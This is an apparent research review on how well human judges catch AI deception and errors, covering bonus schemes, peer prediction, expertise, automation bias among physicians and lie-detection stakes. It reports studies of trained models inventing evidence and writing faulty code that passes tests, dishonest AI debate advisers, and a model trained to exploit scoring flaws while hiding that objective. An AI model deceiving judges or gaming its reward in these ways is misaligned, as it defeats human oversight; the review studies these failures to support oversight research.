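In the first row, judges went from slightly better than guessing to worse. They reported that the trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Its programs were harder to read, and some faulty ones passed every test the judges wrote.

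Lack of effort doesn't explain the change. Readers used their full three minutes for both versions of the model, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained version (558 seconds versus 540) and ran slightly more tests. But the time limit restricted how much effort could help readers. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (pieces of words), or probably more than 3,500 words, and at an ordinary speed a person can read about a fifth of that in three minutes.

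Wen and colleagues scored judges on whether they recognised wrong outputs but didn't separately test whether the model could answer correctly, so some of the wrong outputs may have been mistakes rather than deception.

### How the bonus rewarded certainty

Judges in both the reading and programming tasks could choose 100% or 75% confidence in either verdict, or "unsure". For reading, they earned $3 for a correct evaluation and $1.50 otherwise, so they gained nothing by admitting doubt. For programming, they earned $9 if they were correct with 100% confidence, $4 if correct with 75%, $2 if unsure or wrong with 75%, and $1 if wrong with 100%.

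Let p be the chance that a programmer's verdict is right. The expected payment for claiming certainty is

9p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 8p

and the expected payment for reporting 75% is

4p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 2p

If p is the probability that a programmer's verdict is correct, claiming certainty pays more on average than reporting 75% whenever p is above 1/6, and more than the $2 for being unsure whenever p is above 1/8. With only two possible verdicts, the one that seems more likely always has a probability of at least 1/2. So a programmer who wanted to earn as much as possible should have claimed certainty every time, even when guessing at random.

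A proper scoring rule with the same highest and lowest payments would pay $9 minus $8 times the Brier score. Judges would get $8.50 for a correct verdict at 75%, $7 for "unsure" and $4.50 for a wrong verdict at 75%. The table compares the expected payments.

| Chance of being right | Actual bonus: certain | Actual: 75% | Actual: unsure | Brier version: certain | Brier: 75% | Brier: unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
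| 50% | $5.00 | $3.00 | $2.00 | $5.00 | $6.50 | $7.00 |
| 75% | $7.00 | $3.50 | $2.00 | $7.00 | $7.50 | $7.00 |
| 95% | $8.60 | $3.90 | $2.00 | $8.60 | $8.30 | $7.00 |

Under the Brier version, judges earn the most on average by reporting their true confidence, but someone who does no work and answers "unsure" still gets $7. To reward effort more strongly, researchers would have to raise the top payment or charge judges for confident mistakes. Wen and colleagues faced the same problem and deliberately discouraged "unsure" answers. They acknowledge that their bonus was not a proper scoring rule and that readers should interpret the confidence ratings with caution.

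The form of payment weakens the finding that the trained models misled people into *confident* errors. A rating of 100% may mean that a judge felt certain, or only that claiming certainty paid at least as well as a lower rating. The difference in ratings between the two versions of the model is more informative than the ratings themselves, because the payment was the same for both and judges didn't know which version they were seeing. In the programming task, most of the extra false approvals came at 75% confidence, so the programmers can't all have been maximising their earnings.

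The finding on false approvals is more reliable, because the bonus favored neither approving nor rejecting a program. But the researchers counted "unsure" as not approving, so the bonus probably raised false approvals somewhat for both versions by pushing doubtful judges to take a side.

### The dispute over how the models were trained

Three other researchers later examined the study's code and concluded that the training was unrealistic. In the reading task, the main model saw only the beginning of each passage during training, and in about 88% of cases that part didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The model that scored its arguments saw none of the passage, so it couldn't check them. The main model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could learn to sound convincing. In the programming task, training cut short roughly a third of the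 problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code.

The critics reran the training for one of the three settings, the reading task with general chatbot preferences. They supplied the full passages, used a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose to more than 70%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original study. When they shortened the passages again and kept their other changes, accuracy was lower than with the full passages, but the original pattern of approval scores rising while accuracy fell did not return. The missing text therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the result may depend on the choice of model or prompt.

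The original researchers replied that they had made the scoring flawed on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. They said that shortened texts are common in this kind of training, and that they had never told the models to deceive people or directly rewarded them for it. They maintained that the deception was unintended, but accepted that people could disagree about what counts as unintended.

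The critique gives good reason to doubt that ordinary training on human feedback would make models this misleading. It provides much less evidence about the judges, because the critics didn't repeat that part of the study. The judges were screened, experienced and offered bonuses for accuracy, but they still approved between 48% and 70% of the wrong outputs from the trained models. The bonuses didn't stop the models from misleading them, however the models became persuasive. But all the judges could earn a bonus, so the study can't show whether they would have done worse without one.

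### Larger payments to crowd workers

Raising the payment for each task can encourage people to do more tasks without doing them better. Mason and Watts found this in 2009 with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing platform. The tasks included ordering images and finding words in a jumble of letters, according to *Pay rates and subject performance in social science experiments*. Workers who earned more also thought their work was worth more, so they felt no better paid than the others. The payment scheme mattered more than the amount. Paying for a completed quota produced better work at lower cost than paying for each piece. If deception judges earn a fixed sum for each transcript, raising that sum might similarly lead them to judge more transcripts, but no more carefully.

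In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) found that larger payments can improve quality under the right conditions. They asked 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers to find 20 spelling mistakes in an article for 50 cents. Workers caught 1.3 more mistakes on average when they could earn another $1 for finding 75% of the mistakes that others found. An unconditional extra $1 worked about as well but cost more, because everyone received it.

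In further tests, bonuses improved performance when the cut-off was anywhere from 25% to 75%, but a 100% cut-off had no clear benefit, perhaps because some people gave up. A 5-cent bonus had little or no effect. Bonuses also helped workers spot differences between images, but not transcribe speech with heavy accents. Workers transcribed only 75.4% of that speech correctly without a bonus, so they had room to improve, but apparently trying harder didn't help.

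Ho and colleagues suggest testing whether a bonus is likely to help by running a small pilot with flat pay and checking whether people who spend longer do better. This was true in the spelling and image tasks, but not in the transcription tasks. Researchers could run the same kind of pilot with AI transcripts before paying for a larger study. The test costs little, but it isn't conclusive, since careful people might be both slower and more skilled.

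The experiment also showed that workers on flat pay don't always expect to be paid regardless of how well they work. When the researchers guaranteed payment to anyone who found a single mistake, workers without a bonus found 1.5 fewer mistakes. They had apparently been working partly to avoid rejection, which loses a worker the payment and damages their reputation. Xu and colleagues accepted only workers with an approval rate of at least 80% and reviewed submissions by hand, so their judges may have had a similar reason to take care despite the flat hourly rate.

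### Inattention and AI assistance

Paying for accuracy is useful only if workers read the items, so researchers often include attention checks, which are questions that anyone reading should get right. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) describes a typical version. Each bundle of 30 posts contained three with an instruction to choose a particular label, and the researchers discarded the work of anyone who failed two of them.

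Such checks catch people who click at random, but someone can pass them and still skim a long record of an AI agent's work. Selecting workers by reputation isn't a reliable substitute. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026) required a 98% approval rate and at least 1,000 completed tasks on Mechanical Turk, and still found workers who labelled posts without reading them. The researchers identified these workers by their low agreement with others, and agreement improved after they replaced the labels. This method is riskier in studies of deception, because a judge who is the only one to notice well-hidden sabotage will also disagree with the others.

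Workers can also ask a chatbot to do the task. The best current figures for Prolific come from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), which matched 408 workers' ChatGPT histories with records of 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. Although 68.4% of these workers had used ChatGPT for a study at least once, it contributed to only 1% of submissions, and this share showed no clear increase over time. Of the 408 workers, 21 accounted for 64.1% of the assisted submissions.

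These workers all used ChatGPT at least weekly, which may make the estimate too high for Prolific as a whole, but the researchers couldn't see their use of other chatbots. The rate also differs between studies. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* reports keystroke data from three Prolific studies in which about 9% of 928 participants submitted answers they probably hadn't written themselves. These participants scored up to 1.5 standard deviations higher than the others. Fully automated participants seem to be rarer. *The AI agent debate in online research* (Bradley, 2026) describes a comparison of ten platforms in which they made up at most 1% of responses on every platform except Mechanical Turk. Bradley is the chief executive of Prolific, which has a commercial interest in that result.

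If only 1% of judges used a chatbot, a study's average accuracy would barely change, but the share may be higher in a deception study with long transcripts and a generous bonus, because Sehgal and colleagues found more assistance in studies that were longer or better paid. Better scores might then reflect the chatbot's ability to spot deception, not the judges'. Prolific's detector for AI-written answers covers only open-ended questions, so it wouldn't catch this if the judges only had to choose "honest" or "deceptive". Rejection is not much of a deterrent either, since participants were paid for all 60 assisted submissions that had a payment decision and for which the researchers could confirm a ban on AI.

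### Payment without ground truth

All the bonuses described so far require an answer key or a reliable substitute for one. When nobody knows which items are deceptive, a study can instead pay judges for agreeing with one another. But if deception is rare, judges can collect nearly every bonus by always answering "honest".

Peer prediction tries to avoid this by paying for agreement beyond what the usual frequency of each answer would produce. In the version described by Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, a judge's score is

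log P(other's answer | judge's answer) − log P(other's answer)

This measures how much the judge's answer helps to predict someone else's. Suppose that judges call 20% of transcripts deceptive, and that when one does so, there is a 60% chance that another does too. These figures imply that when one judge says "honest", there is a 10% chance that another says "deceptive". Using natural logarithms, the scores are:

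| Judge's answer | Other judge says "deceptive" | Other judge says "honest" |
|---|---|---|
| "Deceptive" | +1.10 | −0.69 |
| "Honest" | −0.69 | +0.12 |

Judges can expect to score higher by reporting what they think, provided that the other judge is truthful too. A judge who thinks a transcript is deceptive can expect to score 0.38 for saying so and −0.37 for saying "honest". One who thinks it is honest can expect 0.04 for saying so and −0.51 for saying "deceptive". If everyone always answers "honest", the answers predict nothing and everyone scores zero.

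Qiu and colleagues prove that truthful answers are an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying while the others are truthful, and that no other equilibrium has a higher expected payment. The proof assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs about how likely each combination of answers is. They also prove an approximate version for large groups whose beliefs differ. Their experiments used the method to evaluate and train language models, not to pay human judges.

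Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011) summarises a Mechanical Turk experiment in which Shaw, Horton and Chen compared many incentive schemes. The two that worked best were the Bayesian Truth Serum, a form of peer prediction, and a penalty for disagreeing with other workers. Each raised the average number of correct answers by almost 0.5, from 2.08 in the control group. The schemes also led workers to think about how others would respond, which may have helped as much as the money.

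Peer prediction encourages judges to report what they believe, but it can't correct a mistake they share. The crowd workers who read the SHADE-Arena transcripts, for example, seem to have missed much of the same sabotage. Under peer prediction, they could have earned a bonus for agreeing that a sabotaged transcript was honest. They might also have agreed to judge by something quick to check, such as the transcript's length, and earned a bonus without looking for deception.

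## Does knowing the subject, or knowing AI systems, help a judge?

Paying judges can get them to look harder, but it can't give them the knowledge they need to recognise a problem. For judges of AI systems, that could be knowledge of the subject or of how AI systems fail.

Subject knowledge helps, but specialists still accept many wrong answers from AI systems, sometimes after reaching the right answer themselves. People who often use chatbots for writing can be extremely good at recognising AI-written text, though it's unclear whether this helps them notice deception. In most comparisons between experts and other people, the groups also differ in their tools, time or motivation, so it's hard to tell how much of the difference in results comes from knowledge.

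### Judging claims about an unread story

One way to measure the value of subject knowledge is to withhold it from judges, as Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) did in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. They asked judges questions about science-fiction stories the judges hadn't read. Each question had two possible answers. In some sessions, called consultancies, the judge questioned a single adviser who had read the story and argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. In debates, two advisers argued for opposite answers. Advisers could show the judge short quotes from the story, which the software marked as genuine. Some advisers were people and others were GPT-4.

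*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of question, with GPT-4-Turbo as the adviser. For each argument, the model wrote 16 versions and the software picked the one that seemed most persuasive. Some judges answered without any help.

| What the judge had | Correct, Michael and colleagues | Correct, Khan and colleagues |
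|---|---|---|
| Only the question and answers | – | 60% |
| One human adviser | 74% | – |
| One AI adviser | 80% | 78% |
| Two opposing human advisers | 84% | – |
| Two opposing AI advisers | 78% | 88% |
| The whole story (estimates) | 92.5% | At least 89% |

Reading the story therefore raised judges' accuracy by about 30 percentage points compared with having no help. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, debate between AI advisers closed most of that gap. Michael and colleagues found no such benefit from AI debates, apparently because their AI debaters offered little new evidence and often repeated quotes.

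The consultancies also test deception detection, because the judge had to decide whether the adviser was defending a false answer. Judges rejected the false answer in 87% of sessions with a dishonest AI and accepted the true one in 74% of sessions with an honest AI, which gives a d′ of about 1.8. Dishonest human advisers fooled judges 40% of the time. Judges' overall accuracy with human advisers was 74%. If half of those advisers were honest, judges must have believed about 88% of the honest ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.4.

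Both values are far above the 0.20 typical for judges of human liars, even though these judges knew nothing about the subject. But the judges knew that half the advisers were dishonest, and they could keep asking questions and trust the quotes. The quotes seem to matter a lot. In tests with AI judges, Khan and colleagues found that accuracy fell when advisers could only argue, because those defending a wrong answer could lie more easily. The main weakness of consultancy was that a dishonest adviser could leave out the most important passage, which contributed to 52% of the judges' mistakes with human advisers.

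Future AI advisers may deceive people more often than this one did. Michael and colleagues suggest that it had little success because GPT-4 was bad at arguing for wrong answers. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges became less accurate as single advisers became more persuasive.

### Specialists who check AI answers

Doctors, lawyers and scientists already check AI answers in fields they know well. Most studies of this work involve mistakes that a model made on its own or that researchers planted, so these studies don't show whether specialists can tell a lie from an honest error. They are still relevant, because a doctor who doesn't notice that a recommendation is wrong won't notice that it is deceptive either.

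Experience can help people resist bad advice, but experienced people still sometimes follow it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which established trust. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
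|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were right, so a test using only correct suggestions would have missed the effect of experience. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced group was more than twice as accurate as the least experienced, but was still wrong in more than half of cases.

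Specialists can also abandon a correct answer they already have. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 physicians from 21 countries on dermatology questions. Twenty of them had practised for at least ten years since their residency. The physicians first answered each question alone. They then saw an AI's answer with citations to medical sources, rated whether the citations supported it, and could change their own answers. The AI raised their average accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%.

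In 48 cases, a physician answered correctly before the AI gave a wrong answer. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no citation supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought one did. The researchers didn't assign supportive citations at random, so part of the difference may arise because physicians who found an answer convincing also rated its sources generously. Even so, physicians who could answer the question themselves often gave up their answer when the AI's wrong one seemed to have evidence behind it. A deceptive AI could choose citations that make its wrong answers look supported to a specialist.

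Results from ordinary work and from simulations of it are mixed:

- In 16 Kenyan primary care clinics, reviewers found harmful AI recommendations in 115 of 1,469 patient records, according to *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*. Clinicians left 67 of those recommendations in the final record.
- PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises an experiment in which primary care physicians checked AI-drafted replies to patients. On average, they missed two-thirds of the drafts that contained errors.
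- Cardiologists did better in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*. They reported clinically significant inventions in 6.5% of the AI's responses, and the researchers conclude that cardiologists usually notice them.

The cardiologists may have succeeded partly because of the type of error. One made-up finding was a heart abnormality that the scan report didn't mention, which a reader could catch by checking the report. The Kenyan clinicians' decisions are harder to interpret, because a harmful recommendation might be missing from the final record even if nobody recognised the danger.

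### Errors that need a lookup and errors that need an expert

The kind of checking an error requires matters, as legal filings show. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, found more than 1,000 court filings with citations that an AI had fabricated, and the number has grown each year. Anyone with access to a legal database can discover that a case doesn't exist, so these filings suggest that many people aren't checking. However, some filers had no lawyer, and Liu and colleagues point out that people without a commercial database subscription are at a disadvantage. The number of filings also can't be used to calculate a hit rate, because nobody knows how many fabrications lawyers removed before filing.

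It takes more expertise to notice that a real case doesn't support the claim attached to it. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described legal AI tools that wrote plausible answers about the insanity defence but cited real cases that didn't support them. A lawyer has to read and understand the case to catch this. Deception by omission or misleading emphasis would probably be at least as hard to catch.

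Few studies compare specialists with laypeople on the same AI answers. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated chatbots' medical answers. Laypeople found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians considered them more accurate and complete. They trusted Gemini's answers more when physicians considered them more accurate. Fifteen raters are too few for firm conclusions, but the ChatGPT result suggests that clarity can be a poor guide to accuracy for people who can't check the content. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often than other clinicians do, and that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify.

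### Familiarity can change trust instead of accuracy

Knowing a subject may also make someone more willing to believe claims about it. *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News* (2025) compared how well South Africans and people from other countries judged news about South Africa. The South Africans were better at recognising true stories but worse at spotting fakes written by an AI. The researchers attributed the difference to greater trust, so local knowledge seems to have affected how readily they believed stories more than how well they told real from fake. South Africans relied more on their own knowledge and on concrete details, which a model can easily invent, while the others paid more attention to writing quality and logic.

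Judges may also have strong opinions about the subject. The stories that Michael and colleagues used gave judges no reason to favour either answer in advance, but *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19, with crowd workers who held either mainstream or sceptical views. Both groups were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy. Among mainstream judges who were wrong at the start and stayed wrong, consultancy raised confidence by 20.0%, compared with 9.9% for debate. A single persuasive adviser can therefore make people surer of a mistake even when their general view of the subject is sound.

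### Recognising text written by an AI

The strongest evidence that knowledge of AI systems helps comes from experiments on authorship. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked freelancers whether a person or a language model had written each article. The first batch contained 30 human articles and 30 by GPT-4o. Four people who rarely or never used such models, or didn't use them for writing, recognised 56.7% of the AI articles and mistook 51.7% of the human ones for AI, a d′ of about 0.13. Five people who used them for writing recognised 92.7% of the AI articles and mistook about 4% of the human ones, a d′ of about 3.2.

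The size of this gap is partly due to how the researchers chose their experts. One of the five people in the pilot did very well, so they recruited ten more with similar backgrounds in editing or writing and frequent use of language models. Five of the ten passed a short test, and four of those five then got at least 54 of the 60 articles right. Only these four joined the original high scorer as "experts", so high accuracy on the first batch was a condition of entry. The other six recruits didn't qualify, despite their apparently suitable experience.

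The later batches are a fairer test, because the researchers had already chosen the experts and gave them no feedback. Across 240 new articles, including some AI-generated ones meant to sound human, the five experts' majority vote was wrong only once. That is too consistent to be luck, and it shows that some frequent users are exceptionally good at this task. It doesn't show that frequent use is enough, because all five also worked with language professionally, and their skill may come from the combination of the two.

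Judges who have proven skilled at spotting AI text can still fail when a different model writes it. One expert recognised at least 86% of AI articles in each of the first three batches, but only 16.7% of those by OpenAI's newer o1-pro model and none of those that o1-pro had written to avoid detection. This expert had started to treat contractions and slang as signs of a human author. The other experts used different clues, so the majority vote stayed accurate.

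Subject specialists aren't necessarily good at recognising AI-written text. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a test in which health professionals correctly identified 73% of messages by GPT-3.5 but only 50% of those by doctors, which gives a d′ of about 0.6. They knew more medicine than the freelancers but probably had less practice at spotting patterns in chatbot writing.

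### How far does self-reported expertise go?

Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, report a smaller effect in a much larger group, based on 2,318 judgments of news items from 1,054 people. Self-reported expertise correlated with accuracy about authorship at r = 0.35, accounting for about 12% of the variation. People rated their own familiarity with fake news, so the measure didn't test what they knew about journalism or AI.

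About 98% of the items in *Can Humans Tell?* were machine-written, and participants didn't know this. Someone who called everything machine-written would have been right almost every time. People familiar with fake news may simply have been more suspicious. *Interrupting the Chain*, a later analysis from the same researchers and platform, supports this explanation, since familiarity correlated with suspicion at 0.20 but with accuracy at less than 0.12. The large share of machine-written items doesn't directly explain the 0.29 correlation in *Can Humans Tell?* between familiarity and accuracy about whether the news was genuine. But the later analysis gives little reason to rely on self-reported expertise when choosing judges.

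Skill at recognising AI-written text may not help a judge detect deception. The experts studied by Russell and colleagues looked for words that AI models favour, such as "crucial", predictable sentence structures and quotations that all sounded alike. These can appear in a model's honest statements as well as its lies. The researchers didn't investigate factual accuracy, because the experts rarely seemed to use it as a clue. Long experience with one model might help an overseer notice when it behaves unusually, but these experiments didn't test that.

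### Does training about AI help people catch its errors?

Telling people how AI systems fail can encourage them to check the systems' answers, but perhaps only on some tasks. Scientific American describes a Boston University experiment in which researchers warned students that ChatGPT often summarises academic sources inaccurately and has trouble with complex mathematics. The warning made students more likely to verify summaries but had no significant effect on how often they verified mathematics.

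More extensive training doesn't remove the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan had completed a 20-hour course that covered what language models can do and how to evaluate their output critically. They diagnosed six fictional patients and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with error-free recommendations. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points.

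That average includes the three patients for whom both groups received good advice. If the errors affected only the other three, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the bad advice may have been larger. But every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the course made them less vulnerable, or by how much.

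### Specialists who search for a hidden objective

Overseers who know AI well might do more than read a system's answers. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the kind of automated scoring used in reinforcement learning from human feedback, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams of researchers, who didn't know the objective, had up to three days to find it.

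Three teams found the objective. They could inspect the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and search its training data. They also used sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal activity into parts that are easier to interpret. The fourth team could only chat with the model, as an ordinary user would, and didn't find the objective.

All four teams had relevant expertise, so the result suggests that access mattered a great deal, although one unsuccessful team is weak evidence. The training data was also unusually revealing because it included invented documents that described the flaws the model had learned to exploit. A real developer might have no such documents. The experiment shows that specialists with good tools can uncover a hidden objective, but it can't provide a false-alarm rate because it included no honest model that a team could wrongly accuse.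 It also had no team of laypeople for comparison, so it can't separate the value of the specialists' knowledge from that of their access.

### Who counts as an expert?

Researchers use "expert" and "non-expert" for very different people. The label can depend on a judge's profession, test score, self-rating or access to information, as the table shows.

| Study | Description of the judges | What the description meant |
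|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Non-experts | Had not read the story; most were competitive student debaters |
| Khan and colleagues | Non-experts | Had not read the story; the best 21 of 30 recruits after screening |
| Russell and colleagues | Experts | Freelancers who wrote or edited with AI and passed an accuracy test |
| Loth and colleagues | People with domain expertise | Rated themselves as familiar with fake news |
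| Chanda and colleagues | Physicians | Worked in dermatology, including three residents |
| *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* | AI-trained physicians | Registered physicians who had taken a 20-hour course |

A "non-expert" who debates competitively may be much better than average at questioning a dishonest adviser. Michael and colleagues found large differences among their 19 participants. The better half of the judges were right in at least 90% of human debates, compared with 84% overall. Khan and colleagues screened people for agreement with other judges and for the quality of their explanations, so their results describe careful, selected people who lacked one kind of knowledge. The same is true of the freelancers and students in the study by Wen and colleagues and, to a lesser extent, of the crowd workers with AI-testing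 experience recruited by Xu and colleagues.

Profession is a more familiar qualification, but a judge's profession may not match the task. Police officers' experience with liars hardly helps them judge strangers on video. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten specialists checked AI answers about research papers, and all ten noticed some kind of incorrect answer without being prompted. A software developer who took part focused instead on technical matters, such as whether the model could extract information from different formats. Someone who oversees an AI research assistant might need both subject knowledge and technical knowledge, or a colleague who has the kind they lack.

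Judges' confidence is a poor substitute for testing their accuracy. In the experiment by Russell and colleagues, the non-experts were guessing but rated their confidence at 4.03 out of 5, close to the experts' 4.39. When judges in the human debates run by Michael and colleagues were at least 95% sure, they were right 88% of the time. Khan and colleagues found that debate judges were somewhat underconfident, so overconfidence isn't inevitable.

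### Knowledge, motivation, time and tools

Experts often have other advantages besides knowledge. The freelancers in the authorship study earned $2 per article and had to write a paragraph explaining each verdict, which encouraged them to read closely. But the non-experts worked under the same conditions and still did no better than chance, so effort alone can't explain the gap between the two groups. Michael and colleagues paid their judges by the hour regardless of accuracy, but ranked them on a leaderboard with a proper scoring rule. We can't tell how much wanting to win contributed to their results.

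Time varies even more. The teams that searched for a hidden objective had days, while the crowd workers studied by Xu and colleagues spent about three minutes on each question. In *Interrupting the Chain*, people who took longer than 34 seconds were right about whether news was genuine 74.1% of the time, compared with 67.3% for faster answers. Participants chose their own pace, so the difference may have arisen because more careful people took longer. Lack of time probably does not explain the errors of the AI-trained physicians, who had 75 minutes for six cases.

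A second trial with AI-trained physicians comes closer to isolating the effect of a tool. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, researchers randomly assigned 72 physicians to see ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations either alone or with extra information, and again planted errors in half of the recommendations. The extra information was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, which combined the opinions of three other language models. It raised the physicians' scores by 7.6 percentage points. Because the researchers assigned it at random, differences in medical knowledge or AI training are unlikely to explain the gain.

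AI checkers may already need little help from specialists to catch some errors. In *MedPhysBench* (2026), five recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each caught at least 96.7% of the errors that researchers had planted in medical physics calculations, and wrongly flagged at most 4% of the correct calculations. Most of the errors were large, and half the calculations contained an error. If only one calculation in a thousand were wrong, a checker that caught 96.7% of errors and flagged 4% of correct calculations would raise about 41 false alarms for each error it caught. Someone who understood medical physics would still have to work out which alarm was real.

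## What changes when the consequences are real?

A detective who believes a murderer's alibi may leave a dangerous person free, and the murderer has a strong reason to make the alibi convincing. In most experiments, neither the judge nor the liar faces such stakes. Critics have long argued that these experiments make people look worse at detecting lies than they are.

Human senders tend to look more suspicious when they have more at stake, whether or not they are lying, so their lies aren't clearly easier to identify. Raising the stakes for judges probably affects how readily they accuse someone more than how well they tell deception from honesty. The main exception is that people who have to answer for their decisions sometimes check the evidence more carefully.

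### Do liars give themselves away when they have more to lose?

According to the leakage hypothesis, liars with a lot to lose feel strong emotions that they can't completely hide. In *The ability to detect deceit generalizes across different types of high-stakes lies*, Frank and Ekman (1997) argued that fear of being caught, guilt or disgust can show in a liar's face or voice. They found that people who were good at spotting one kind of high-stakes lie also tended to be good at spotting another, and at recognising very brief facial expressions. If the hypothesis is right, experiments with trivial lies understate people's accuracy because the liars have no strong emotions to reveal.

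In *Police Lie Detection Accuracy*, O'Sullivan, Frank and colleagues (2009) used this argument to explain why police officers often do badly in experiments. They compared 31 groups of officers from 23 studies in eight countries and found that groups judging high-stakes lies were significantly more accurate than groups judging low-stakes ones.

Their definition of high stakes was broad, however. A lie qualified if it was personally involving or could bring the liar substantial rewards or punishments. According to Humintell's *Police Lie Detection Accuracy* (2010), a training company's summary of the research, this included lies about strongly held opinions, so a student who lied about their firm views on the death penalty could count as a high-stakes liar. The studies probably also differed in ways other than their stakes. Police officers are more familiar with lies about crimes than with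 lies about opinions, which could explain some of the difference.

Recordings of real police interviews provide more realistic evidence. In *Detecting true lies*, Mann, Vrij and Bull (2004) showed 99 police officers 54 clips of suspects lying or telling the truth. The officers were right 65% of the time, well above the usual 54%, and accuracy in four similar studies of officers ranged from 64% to 72%. But the researchers weren't allowed to show the recordings to anyone outside the police, so we can't tell from these studies whether the officers' experience or the suspects' stakes explain the higher accuracy.

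The officers also don't seem to have succeeded by noticing fear. Vrij reports in *Why Professionals Fail to Catch Liars and How They Can Improve* that officers did worse the more they believed in the signs that police manuals recommend, such as looking away and fidgeting. Officers who mentioned cues in the suspect's story tended to do better. In an earlier study, 16 suspects in serious cases such as murder, rape and arson paused more and blinked less when they lied. People blink more when they are nervous and less when they are thinking hard, so this suggests mental effort. Vrij adds that many of the suspects had probably been interviewed by police before and may have been less nervous than first-time suspects.

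In *High stakes lies*, Wright Whelan, Wagstaff and Wheatcroft (2015) tested 70 police officers and 37 students on 36 televised appeals for help with missing or murdered relatives. In half of the appeals, the person appealing was involved in the crime, and a court later convicted them. The police were right 72% of the time and the students 68%. The police were better than the students at recognising deceptive appeals but no better at recognising honest ones.

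The students' result is the best support here for the leakage hypothesis, since they had no police experience and took part for course credit. But they also received a short summary of each case, including how the person appealing was related to the victim, which may have helped them guess who was guilty. The study also had no low-stakes appeals for comparison. By contrast, *The truth about lies* (2010) reports that when Vrij and Mann showed police officers similar clips of people pleading for help, the officers did no better than chance.

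### Honest people feel the pressure too

Hartwig and Bond (2014), in *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues*, tested the leakage hypothesis on a much larger body of research. They gathered data on 144 groups of senders, who had produced 26,866 messages, and asked how well a statistical formula could tell lies from truths using two or more cues. They estimated that such formulas would be right about 68% of the time on new messages. This figure measures how much evidence the messages contain. Human judges do worse, partly because they must decide without first seeing many similar messages labelled as lies or truths.

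Lies were about equally detectable whatever the liar's motivation. The correlation between the formulas' predictions and the truth was 0.55 for highly motivated senders, 0.48 for moderately motivated ones and 0.54 for those with no special motivation. The difference between 0.55 and 0.54 is less than one percentage point of accuracy. Strong emotion also made little difference (the correlation was 0.55 with it and 0.51 without).

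Only 16 of the 144 groups were highly motivated, so the analysis could have missed a modest effect. But most of the senders in those 16 groups were covering up a crime in a real investigation, where the leakage hypothesis predicts the clearest signs. Hartwig and Bond didn't test whether high-stakes liars give different signs from other liars. If they do, a judge who had learned from trivial lies might look for the wrong signs.

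One explanation for the result is that high stakes affect honest people too. An innocent murder suspect may be just as frightened as a guilty one, so judges can't tell them apart by their fear. Bond and DePaulo's data fit this explanation. In the studies they collected, motivated senders looked more deceptive whether they were lying or telling the truth, particularly when judges could see them, but their lies were no easier to detect.

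If a study reports only how many lies judges catch, this effect could look like leakage. Take judges who catch 47% of lies and wrongly accuse 39% of honest senders, as in the earlier worked example of d′. Suppose high stakes make every sender look 0.3 standard deviations more dishonest and the judges don't adjust. Their hit rate rises to 59% and their false-alarm rate rises to 51%. They are still right 54% of the time, and d′ is still 0.20.

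Some laboratory experiments do support the leakage hypothesis. Vrij lists several in which lies were easier to detect when researchers raised the stakes, although the stakes were never really high. In one of them, DePaulo, Lanier and Davis found in 1983 that motivated liars were easier to catch when judges could observe nonverbal behaviour, but harder when judges had only the liars' words.

### An AI system with more at stake

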